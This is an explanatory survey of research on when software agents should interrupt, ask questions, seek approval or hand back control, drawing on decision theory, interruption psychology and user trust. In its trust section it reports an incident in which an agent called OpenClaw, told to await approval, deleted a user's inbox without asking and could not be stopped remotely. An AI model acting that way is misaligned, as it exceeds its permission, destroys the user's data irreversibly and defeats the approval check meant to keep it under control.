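# When Automated Systems Should Interrupt, Ask or Hand Back Control, and How This Affects User Trust

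## What counts as an interruption, a question or a hand-back

Software that does work for a person sometimes has to involve that person. An email program may ask for confirmation before it deletes a message, and an automated car may return the steering to its driver. Since the 1990s, researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines such as aircraft and industrial plant) have studied when a system should do this and what the drawbacks are. Every stop takes time and attention, but failing to stop can let through a mistake that the person would have caught in seconds. Both may change how much people trust the system and how closely they check its work.

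### A message that fits two folders

Mail sorting was one of the first jobs researchers gave such software. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) considers a program that has learned two habits by watching its user. Messages from David Fleming go into a folder called David, and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" go into a folder called Hockey. When David Fleming sends a message about the hockey pool, the two habits call for different folders.

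The program compares the new message, feature by feature, with messages the user has already filed and computes its distance from each. It gives the most weight to the features that have best predicted the user's choices, so the sender has a weight of 0.90 and the subject 0.88, while the date has only 0.01. Of the four nearest messages, two are in the David folder and two are in Hockey. Each folder's score is the sum of one divided by the distance for each of its messages, so nearer messages count for more. David scores 2.272 and Hockey 2.201, a lead of about 3 percent. Fleming and Cohen suggest calling a choice clear only when the lead passes a fixed margin, such as 10 percent.

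The program could file the message under David anyway, or it could apply a rule that Maes and Kozierok built into an earlier mail agent, described in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993). That agent computed a confidence level for each prediction and compared it with two thresholds. Above the "do-it" threshold, it acted without prior approval. Between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold, it suggested an action, which the user could accept or ignore. Users set both thresholds for each type of action, so they could require more confidence before the agent did anything hard to reverse. Suggestions could be unobtrusive. Maxims, a mail agent from the same laboratory, displayed them in an added column, according to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*.

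With two scores this close, confidence would be very low and an agent of that design would probably do nothing, leaving the user to notice that nothing had happened. Fleming and Cohen wanted the program to ask instead, though not every time. Their program computes a "clarification factor", which depends partly on how important the candidate actions are and how often it has bothered the user lately. If the factor exceeds a "bother threshold" that the user has set, the program opens a window showing both folders and the evidence for each. If not, it adds the question to a "question box", a small counter in the corner of the screen that the user can open when convenient. Once the user picks a folder, the program proposes a general rule so that it need not ask the same question again.

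A pause is any point at which an agent stops its own work to involve a person. The question about the two folders is a clarifying question, a pause to learn what the user wants. An approval request is a pause to get permission for an action the agent has already chosen, as when it proposes the Hockey folder and waits for a yes. Escalation is passing the user a decision that the agent should not or cannot make alone. If the message were a lawyer's offer to settle a dispute, for example, the agent would need to escalate, because no amount of filing history would entitle it to accept. A hand-back returns control of the task itself, as when the agent reports that it can do nothing with the message and leaves the sorting to the user. The question box delays a clarifying question but changes nothing else about it.

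The kinds of pause overlap. A system that asks "File this under Hockey?" is requesting permission, but the answer also reveals a preference. The kinds still differ in how much work they require, since the person may only have to state a wish or may have to take over a job halfway through. Any of them can also turn out to be a needless request, which is a pause that the person would not have wanted if they had known the facts. Needless requests are the counterpart of false alarms. For example, a system might ask where to file a message that the user would have deleted unread.

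### Whose task the pause interrupts

Researchers usually define an interruption as a person leaving work unfinished but intending to return to it. With agents, it matters whose work is interrupted.

In a user-led task, the person does the work and the system interrupts. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes one such system, LookOut, a scheduling program that estimates whether someone reading an email wants to make an appointment, then does nothing, asks, or opens the calendar. In an agent-led task, the agent does the work and involves the person by pausing, though the person may be in a meeting or asleep.

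Someone interrupted in their own task has it in mind and risks losing their place, but someone whom an agent calls back may not have been following the task. They must first find out what the agent has done, why it stopped and what depends on the answer. If they were busy with something else, they also risk losing their place in that. Fleming and Cohen recognized part of this problem and had their program "register" the context by displaying the message in question with its sender, date and subject. This is easy for one email but much harder when an agent has spent two hours changing a large program.

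Most interruption research is about tasks that the user leads, whereas most agents now pause during tasks that the agent leads. Findings about people who lose their place therefore apply best to users who were busy with something else when the agent interrupted. Users who have to catch up on the agent's task may be more like drivers taking over from an automated car, who also have to work out what is happening in a situation the machine was handling.

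### From SCHOLAR to the paperclip

The idea that either side may take the next step is older than mail agents. In 1970, Jaime Carbonell described SCHOLAR, a tutoring program that held a "mixed-initiative" dialogue, in which the student could ask questions as well as answer them. Carbonell also recognized that the program would encounter errors it could not diagnose. Balacheff (2012), in *Did Scholar, the TEL environment of the 70s, involve adaptivity or personnalisation?*, quotes his remedy: "The system could also ask for help when complicated diagnoses appear needed." This is an early description of escalation, although without specifying who would help, presumably a teacher.

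By the 1990s researchers were arguing about whether software should take the initiative at all. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents the two sides as the authors debated them at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He argued that people can take responsibility for an outcome when they can predict what the system will do, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents blurs who is responsible. He also said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off an automatic system when they cannot tell what it will do next, even when it might have helped them.

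Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that the world had outgrown this style of control. A computer's contents no longer stayed where the owner had put them, new users had little training, and the number of tasks kept rising. She argued that people with enough to do have to delegate, and said she would not repair a car engine even if it had a perfect interface. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold the price until near the end of two months. With instructions like these, an agent can skip many of the questions it would otherwise have to ask.

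Maes and Shneiderman ended closer to agreement than they began. Maes insisted that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive software behind the interface if what the user sees stays predictable. They still differed, largely because they had different kinds of task in mind. Maes had deliberately chosen tasks in which an error does little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Her defence of delegation does not cover an agent that can delete a mailbox, at least not without some arrangement for stopping first.

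Microsoft's Office Assistant, the best-known failure of the period, was on sale during the debates. It arrived with Office 97 as an animated paperclip by default and offered help unasked, most famously when someone began to type a letter. Many users hated it, and Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later dropped it. The paperclip is weak evidence that software should not interrupt, although people often cite it as proof. It combined poor guesses, bad timing and a cartoon face, and we cannot tell from its unpopularity which of these users disliked. Shneiderman objected to such faces in particular, and in the debates he called Microsoft's Bob, an earlier product with a playful social interface, a failure. Critics have also objected to software that might stay silent when it should speak up. Salon (2000) attacked a Microsoft project for an agent that would manage mail and calendars,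 partly because the agent might never tell a user that an old friend was in town for a single day.

*Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), a collection of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, offered an alternative to choosing between full automation and full user control. Marti Hearst's introduction describes a flexible strategy in which person and computer each contribute what they do best, when it is most useful. James Allen ranked systems by how much initiative they may take. At the lowest level, a system only volunteers information. At the next, it may start a short side exchange to clarify or correct something. Above that, it may take charge of agreed subtasks, and at the highest level it may negotiate with the person over who leads. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) later allowed goals to come from either the person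 or the system. Present-day agents rank high on Allen's scale because they run whole subtasks alone, but when they pause, they mostly use the short side exchange near the bottom of the scale.

### Trust and reliance

A user may like an agent that asks questions and still fail to check its work. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides the standard terms for separating such attitudes from behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or accepting a filed message without checking it. Researchers who study alarms divide reliance further, into compliance with an alarm that sounds and reliance on silence when none does. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since a pilot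 may trust the automation and have no time to switch it on.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the case at hand. Too much trust invites overreliance. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did. Trust also varies in how specific it is. One user might let an agent archive newsletters but check what it does with invoices, and check more when conditions change, while another trusts the whole system to the same degree.

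In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to pause for her approval before acting, but it began deleting her inbox without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent had handled a test inbox well for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox, which was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. Maes and Kozierok had hoped that an agent which takes on work gradually would give its user time to learn how it decides. Yue took that time, but the test inbox was too small to reveal the problem.

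People who report more trust in automation can also be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman compared people's scores on a "complacency" scale, which measures a general tendency to trust automation, with the share of automation failures they noticed. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting people caught 53.4 percent of the failures and the others caught 18.7 percent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, and they call for more research. Because the scale measured a general disposition, the result does not mean that trusting a particular agent makes people more watchful, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of careless checking.

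The effect of a pause on trust is hard to guess from definitions alone. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A question about the Hockey folder could lower a user's opinion of the agent's performance, because the agent failed to work out the answer, but raise their opinion of its process, because the agent stopped when the evidence was split.

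Only studies of people using such systems can show which effect is larger, and each kind of study has limits. An experiment that randomly assigns people to an agent that asks or one that does not can show that asking made the difference. However, its participants often work for an hour on a task that isn't their own, which is too short a time to grow tired of being asked. Workplace studies observe interruptions where they have real consequences, but the busiest staff may receive the most of them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Usage records can cover months of real approvals without showing whether anyone read the requests before clicking "approve". Interviews can reveal why people approved requests, though people may misremember their own habits. A public mishap like Yue's proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does. An experiment from the 1990s is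 still good evidence about human attention, even if the machine its participants watched is now obsolete.

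## Decision theory on when to act, ask or wait

The mail agents of the 1990s acted above one confidence threshold and made suggestions above a lower one, but users had to set both thresholds by intuition. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate them. For each option, one scores the possible outcomes by how good they would be for the user and averages the scores, weighted by probability. One then picks the option with the highest average. Horvitz applied this method to software assistants in 1999, and researchers who study when AI agents should pause still build on that work.

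### Three options and two thresholds

Suppose a program could open the user's calendar but doesn't know whether the user wants it open. Let p be the probability that they do, which the program estimates from evidence such as the wording of an email. The program can act or wait, and the user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is from the user's point of view. The average, or expected, utility of each option is then:

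act: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

wait: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines. Waiting is better at p = 0 and acting is better at p = 1, so the lines cross somewhere in between, at a threshold that Horvitz calls p∗. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

p∗ = F / (F + M)

Here F is the harm of a false start, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and M is the harm of a missed chance, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The program should act when p is above p∗ and wait when p is below it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, p∗ is 0.5. If a false start is nine times as bad as a missed chance, p∗ is 0.9.

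In an invented example, acting is worth 1 when the user wants it and 0 when they don't. Waiting is worth 0.9 when the user doesn't want the action and 0.4 when they do, since they can still open the calendar by hand. F is then 0.9 and M is 0.6, so p∗ is 0.6.

Asking the user is a third option, with its own pair of utilities. Asking is usually a little worse than opening the calendar for someone who wanted it and usually much better than opening it for someone who didn't, so the line for asking is flatter than the line for acting. If the drawbacks of asking are small enough, the asking line is above the other two in the middle of the graph. The program should ask between the threshold where this line crosses the waiting line and the higher threshold where it crosses the acting line.

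In the example, suppose asking is worth 0.85 when the user wants the action and 0.75 when they don't. Asking beats waiting once p passes 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), which is 0.25. Acting beats asking once p passes 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.15), which is about 0.83. So the program should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.83.

These two utilities assume that the user answers truthfully and the program then does the right thing, which is worth 1 or 0.9, minus a penalty of 0.15 for the bother of answering. If the user is busy and the penalty rises by 0.2 to 0.35, the range of p in which the program should ask shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.61. It nearly disappears because the benefit of an answer is limited. At p = 0.6, where an answer helps most, acting and waiting both average 0.60, and knowing the answer would raise the average to 0.96. If the penalty is greater than the difference, 0.36, the program should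 never ask.

Now suppose the action is irreversible, such as deleting a folder, and doing it when the user doesn't want it has a utility of −9. (Horvitz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change the thresholds.) The program should now ask even a busy user unless p is above 9.55 / 9.90, or about 0.96.

| User | Unwanted action | Wait if p is below | Act without asking if p is above |
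|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Easy to undo | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Busy | Easy to undo | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Free | Irreversible | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Busy | Irreversible | 0.58 | 0.96 |

On these numbers, the system should avoid interrupting a busy user with a guess that is unlikely to be right, since the user being busy raises the lower threshold from 0.25 to 0.58. But it hardly justifies skipping an approval request for an irreversible action, because it lowers the upper threshold only from 0.98 to 0.96.

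The example holds the other utilities fixed, but in practice they also vary with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse for someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. An unwanted calendar window is also less of a nuisance on a larger screen, where it is less likely to cover what the user is reading.

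### LookOut

LookOut, the scheduling assistant, applied this rule to email in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then compared the probability with the two thresholds, which it calculated from default utilities. Users could change the utilities or set the thresholds directly.

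A user who probably wants an appointment may still be reading the message and not want it yet. Horvitz timed how long several people looked at a message before turning to the calendar, and found that the time increased with the message's length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with long messages, and it could learn an individual user's timing from their behavior.

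The 1999 paper lists twelve principles for such systems, and several are about this kind of restraint. A system should consider where the user's attention is and the benefits and drawbacks of waiting before it acts. It should ask when it is unsure of something important, after considering how much a needless question would bother the user. It should behave as people expect a considerate assistant to behave, and users should be able to dismiss a bad guess easily. When it is uncertain, it should do less, but do it correctly. For example, LookOut displayed the whole week if it couldn't work out the day of a meeting.

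Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the manners of a "courteous butler". In one mode, an animated character spoke the system's questions aloud. If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It stayed longer when the user was more likely to want help, and longer still if the system heard the user say "hmm". If the user said "go away", it nodded and left. LookOut kept the sort of cartoon figure that people hated in the Office paperclip, but changed how the system guessed what users wanted and timed its offers of help. A comparison of the two would have been informative, but the paper reports no test of whether people liked LookOut better.

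### Choosing among many questions

LookOut had only one thing to find out, but an agent that books flights could ask about the price, departure time, airline or number of stops, so it has to decide which question to ask as well as whether to ask one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same reasoning to language-model agents. For each candidate question, the agent simulates the possible answers, re-estimates what the user wants after each one, and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. This average improvement is the value of information, which peaked at 0.36 in the calendar example. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking, asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and repeats the calculation after the user answers. When no question has a positive result, the agent acts.

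Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. A correct diagnosis counted for ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so a good rule should ask more questions about the illness. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. However, the researchers set the penalties themselves, so the tests support the rule as a way to balance given numbers but don't show whether the penalties reflect how people feel when an agent interrupts them.

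Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, which tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question added one unit of "attention cost", with up to one more if it was hard to read and another if it was avoidable. A gate adapted from Dong's method did not lower the attention cost, which was 30.7 on a 100-point scale with the gate and 29.5 without it. A fixed limit of one to three questions per task lowered it to 13.7 on average, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions. However, the gate estimated how much information a question would yield, not how much the answer would improve the outcome. Dong's argument depends on that difference, so the result is stronger evidence against the gate than against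 the theory. It does suggest that a simple limit can work better than a calculation if the agent is poor at estimating what it doesn't know.

### When the message can wait

A system can also wait and speak up later rather than staying silent, which is often the best choice when the user is busy now but won't be for long. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) compared the harm of interrupting someone with the harm of letting them find out later, using email as their example.

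Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unread message loses 2 cents of value a minute and that the user will look at their inbox in 20 minutes anyway. An alert now saves 40 cents, so if an interruption costs the user 50 cents, the system should stay silent. If a second message like it arrives soon afterwards, one alert about both saves nearly 80 cents and is worth sending even if the longer alert costs the user 60 cents. Grouping messages helps because the user bears most of the cost of an interruption only once, although adding the two savings together overstates the benefit if the messages are about the same thing.

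The system can only estimate these figures, so it averages over the possibilities. Horvitz and colleagues estimated how disruptive an interruption would be from the probability that the user was writing, in a meeting, chatting and so on. They inferred these probabilities from the user's calendar, keyboard and mouse activity, and the noise in the room. They estimated urgency from features of the message, such as who sent it and phrases like "as soon as possible". In a small check, one of them scored 200 of his own emails by hand, and his scores correlated with the computed ones at 0.9.

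The calculation also depends on when the user would have looked without an alert, and alerts can change this. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off email notifications, some began checking their email more often and others less. A system that treats a user's checking habits as fixed may therefore be wrong about when the user will look if it sends no alert.

A refinement called bounded deferral deals with the user who is busy when a message arrives. The system holds the message until the user is free, but only up to a time limit, after which it interrupts them anyway. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out the best limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the value that the message has lost after a delay of t, and g(t) the probability that the user is still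 busy by then. The expected cost of setting the limit at t is:

W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + the expected cost of delay if the user becomes free before t

The first part covers the case in which the user bears both the full delay and the interruption. If a busy user becomes free at a constant rate λ, the slope of W depends on how f′(t) compares with λc. Waiting a moment longer loses value at the rate f′(t), but the user may become free in that moment and be spared the interruption, which reduces the expected harm at the rate λc. Waiting is worthwhile while f′(t) is below λc.

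If a message loses value at a steady rate, the system needs no limit on how long it waits, because it should either interrupt at once or wait until the user is free. A limit makes sense when the loss speeds up, as it does for a message about a meeting that is about to start. The system should then wait until the value starts to fall quickly and interrupt at that point, unless waiting for the user to be free would still be better on average.

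Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, analysed 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within two minutes. With an average wait of 43 seconds, if interrupting a busy person costs them a dollar, a message should wait unless delay reduces its value by about $1.40 a minute, and few emails are that urgent. In a replay of a week of email for two people, holding messages until the person was free, for at most four minutes, would have cut the alerts that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other.

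These figures probably make waiting look easier than it is. The employees defined "busy" with rules about which application was active and whether anyone was talking nearby, so someone who briefly switched windows could count as free while still thinking about a difficult problem.

An agent that carries on with a guess while it waits for an answer may also build on the wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast an answer loses its value by removing one piece of information from a task and supplying it at a set point along the way. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 percent of the time. The success rate was 78 percent when agents learned the goal a tenth of the way through and 50 percent when they learned it three tenths of the way through. At seven tenths,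 the answer no longer helped. Information about which data to use was less valuable at the start but lost its value more slowly, and it still helped a little at the halfway point. These figures are rough because each average comes from at most 28 cases.

Under bounded deferral, a clarifying question about the goal justifies interrupting a busy person because the loss from delay, f(t), rises steeply. A question about a data source can more often wait for a break. An agent can also avoid this loss by stopping work until the user is free, which wastes only the time it sits idle.

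### Spacing the checks in a long task

Each of these rules covers a single decision. In a long task, an error at step 3 can spoil everything up to step 30, and the agent may not detect it. The designer therefore has to decide how often a person should check the agent's work, even when its uncertainty is low.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and editing a picture. Most followed the same cycle. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirm), went through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while the agent repeated the work from there (redo). Participants reached the correction step in 33 of 40 trials. In two trials, people instead downloaded a spreadsheet and fixed it themselves.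 In three others, participants saw that a cooking game had gone wrong but missed the original mistake because they had expected the agent to fix it later.

The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time a task will take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time still to come is T(i, j), the sum of:

- the time to confirm step j;
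- the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, times the best expected time from j onwards;
- for each step m at which the first error could occur, the probability that it does, times the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct step m, redo steps m to j, and then finish the task from step m − 1 with the best checks from there.

Since there is always a check at the end, a computer can start with the last step and work backwards, recording, for each starting point, the next check that makes the total smallest. Steps can differ in reliability. Zhou and colleagues gave four steps in the middle of a 16-step task a success rate of 75 percent and the others 90 or 95 percent. The best schedule bunched its checks around the four weak steps.

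They then tested the schedule with 48 people, most of whom used language models at least weekly. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in shopping, picture editing and the cooking game, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They were preferred by 39 participants (81 percent), while 7 preferred checking at the end. Most participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. The checks saved about 29 percent of the time when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late.

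The experiment is good evidence that people prefer catching errors partway to discovering them at the end, but much weaker evidence for the formula, because the only alternative tested was checking at the end. No participant tried evenly spaced checks, a check after every step, or choosing when to look. A computer simulation compared the schedule with randomly placed checks. The best random policy used the same number of checks and took only slightly longer, so the number of checks seems to matter far more than their exact position.

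Two features of the test also favoured intermediate checks. First, the researchers planted an error at the same place in both runs of each pair they compared. At the error rates they assumed, about a third of real runs would have had no error, and the extra checks would only have added time to those runs. Second, participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked, so a check took them only as long as reading the screen. Someone called away from other work would also have to find their place in it again afterwards, a delay that experimenters have measured many times.

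The best number of checks falls as the agent becomes more reliable. In the study's simulation of a 16-step editing task, an agent that got 70 percent of its steps right needed a check after nearly every step. The number dropped quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent a single check at the end was best. Most participants rejected that arrangement, but it becomes the right one once errors are rare enough for the length of the task. The study's own error rates describe agents of about 2025, and its schedules would be too cautious for a more reliable agent on the same tasks.

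An older formula from computing explains the pattern. Programs that run for days save their work at intervals so that an error doesn't destroy all of it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the standard reasoning. If saving takes time C and errors occur every μ seconds on average, a program that saves every T seconds spends C/T of its time saving. It loses about another T/(2μ) of its time to errors, since each error destroys half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives Young's formula, T = √(2Cμ). If errors become a hundred times rarer, the interval should be ten times longer.

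We can apply this roughly to the editing task, in which confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and redoing a step 10 seconds. The agent should stop for a check about every 4 steps if 9 steps in 100 fail, every 12 if 1 in 100 fails, and every 39 if 1 in 1,000 fails. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same square-root law for language-model agents, apart from a constant, and adds the condition that each check must take some fixed amount of time or effort, however few steps it covers. If the effort were strictly proportional to the number of steps, batching them would save nothing and the best policy would be to check every step. For a person, the fixed part is stopping what they were doing and working out what the agent is doing, so checks should be fewer and larger when being called back is more disruptive.

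These formulas all measure loss in time and assume that the agent can redo the work. That assumption fails when an agent deletes an inbox or emails the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. This fits the earlier calendar example, in which irreversible harm pushed the threshold for acting alone to 0.96 or higher. Spaced checks for ordinary steps work well alongside approval requests before the few steps that the user could not undo.

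### What the theory leaves out, and what it predicts

The calculations so far assume that the user reads and considers every question as carefully as the first, and answers truthfully. People may not keep this up. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), for example, found that reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time.

Even slight inattention by the user greatly changes when the program should ask. If the user in the earlier example, who is free and faces an irreversible action, approves one request in ten without reading it, the value of asking about an unwanted action falls from 0.75 to −0.24, because one time in ten the user approves the action by mistake. The lower threshold for asking rises from 0.25 to 0.72, so between those values the program should now leave the action alone instead of asking. Horvitz's rule has no term for how reliably the user reads requests.

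*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) models systems that repeatedly choose among several actions and learn from the results. In the model, an action loses some of its effect each time the system uses it and recovers while the system leaves it unused. The paper tests this with a simulation, based on data from a real trial, of an exercise app that sends motivational messages. A policy that tracked the fading and recovery produced about 1,000 more steps a day than policies that didn't. By the same logic, a needless request makes the user less attentive to the next one, which may be important. A rule that ignores this effect will ask too often. How many extra requests it makes depends on how fast people's attention fades and recovers, which can't be derived from the theory.

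The utilities also leave out trust. They cover how well the task goes and how much the user is bothered, but not what the user thinks of the agent afterwards. To predict how people will judge pauses, we have to assume that they welcome a pause when its benefit to them outweighs the bother. On that assumption, people should welcome questions that only they can answer, especially early in a task, and requests before an action they could not undo. They should resent a question whose answer the agent could have looked up. Zhang and colleagues contrast two agents that each ask a customer one question. One asks the customer to confirm the only order they have, which it could have done without them. The other proposes a replacement product and asks for approval, which only the customer can give.

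People will probably also want fewer checks as an agent shows that it is reliable. One of Zhou's participants compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until the employee had got things right several times. A fixed schedule of checks will therefore probably become more annoying over time, even if it was appropriate at first.

Approval requests for irreversible actions are harder to predict. If the threshold for acting alone is 96 percent, an agent that is 95 percent sure should still ask, even though the user will say yes 19 times out of 20. Nearly all of these requests will look needless afterwards, but asking is still the correct policy. As agents become more accurate, users will approve an even larger share of requests and be more tempted to stop reading them.

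Users may also prefer a different frequency of checks from the one the formula gives. Zhou's participants wanted frequent checks for important tasks such as planning a trip, but few for filling a grocery cart, because they thought shopping was easy. The agents often failed at shopping, so the model scheduled more frequent checks for it.

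## Experiments and workplace studies on the cost of interruptions

To decide when to ask, a system needs an estimate of how much a question will bother the person answering it. In the decision theory of the 1990s, the designer or user supplied this estimate as a number. Psychologists have since measured some of the effects of interruptions, including how long people take to return to their task, how many mistakes they then make and how annoyed they feel. They can also explain fairly well why interruptions make people lose their place, which helps show how far these results apply to AI agents.

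### How people lose their place and find it again

Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued in *Memory for goals* that people remember goals in the same way as other things, and therefore forget them in the same way too. Early models of problem solving had instead assumed, largely for convenience, that the mind keeps its goals in a stack, where finishing the newest goal uncovers the one beneath. Under that assumption, someone who took a phone call while writing a report would remember the report as soon as the call ended.

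In their model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal directs behaviour. Activation depends on n, the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T, the number of seconds since they formed it:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Concentrating on a new goal raises n quickly, by about ten a second. Once the person starts the work, n grows slowly while T keeps increasing, so activation falls. Old goals also fade, but they don't disappear. Because activation fluctuates at random, an old goal occasionally becomes more active than the one the person is trying to follow.

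Suppose a writer spends two seconds fixing on a goal, such as checking a date in the third paragraph. Then n is 20 and the goal's activation is 2.65. A message arrives, and 30 seconds later the activation has dropped to 1.26. The writer formed the goal of answering the message 12 seconds ago, with the same effort, so its activation is still 1.75. Even after the writer has answered the message, that goal is more active than the goal of checking the date, and the writer wonders what they were doing before.

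Waiting doesn't help, because the older goal stays less active than the newer one as both fade. The writer needs a cue that is linked to the goal in memory and gives it extra activation. The cursor in the third paragraph might be enough. But a cue works only if the person thought of it together with the goal before leaving the task and comes across it again on returning. Altmann and Trafton therefore expected the "interruption lag" to be important. This is the short time between learning of an interruption and attending to it, such as while a phone is ringing, and people can use it to note where they are in the task.

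Altmann and Trafton had fitted their model to data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, so its account of interruptions was still untested. In *Task Interruption* (2004), they tested it by measuring the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the interrupted task. Ninety-six students played a game in which they supplied tanks with fuel and ammunition and sent them to destinations. Thirty times in an hour, the computer interrupted the game for 30 to 45 seconds and had them classify objects on a radar screen. When the game came back, students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first action, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

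The students had between two and eight seconds' warning of each interruption. During the warning, half could still see the game and half saw a blank screen. Seeing the game made no difference when the warning lasted two or four seconds, but students who had eight seconds resumed faster if they could see it. However, students who saw the game didn't get faster with longer warnings, so the result fits the theory less well than it seems to. The difference arose because students who saw a blank screen got slower, perhaps because their minds wandered.

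Other experiments support the role of cues more clearly. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving a similar puzzle and found that they resumed faster if they had a chance to prepare before the break, and more slowly if the experimenters changed the visual cues before they came back. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people took longer to resume after longer or more demanding interruptions. The model predicts this too, because the old goal's activation falls with time and a demanding interruption leaves little opportunity to rehearse it.

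### Errors after a few seconds

Most of these delays last only a second or two, which hardly matters in an office, but mistakes can matter more. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) asked 300 students to repeat a cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at N, whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so students had to remember where they were.

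About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterward, students did the wrong step 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, and the error rates were 4.3 percent immediately afterward and 2.0 percent on later steps. So there were about four extra errors per hundred longer interruptions and about two per hundred shorter ones.

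After the interruption, students were no more likely than usual to choose the right step and then answer it incorrectly. The interruption made some of them lose their place but did not make them less attentive in general, and they were back to normal by the second step.

The 2.8-second interruptions took about as long as a single step of the task, so simple fading of memory over time can't explain the errors they caused. Altmann and colleagues suggest that each step normally helps to activate the next, and that moving attention elsewhere breaks this chain. Shortening approval requests helps, but if this explanation is right, even a request that takes three seconds to answer can disrupt what the person was doing.

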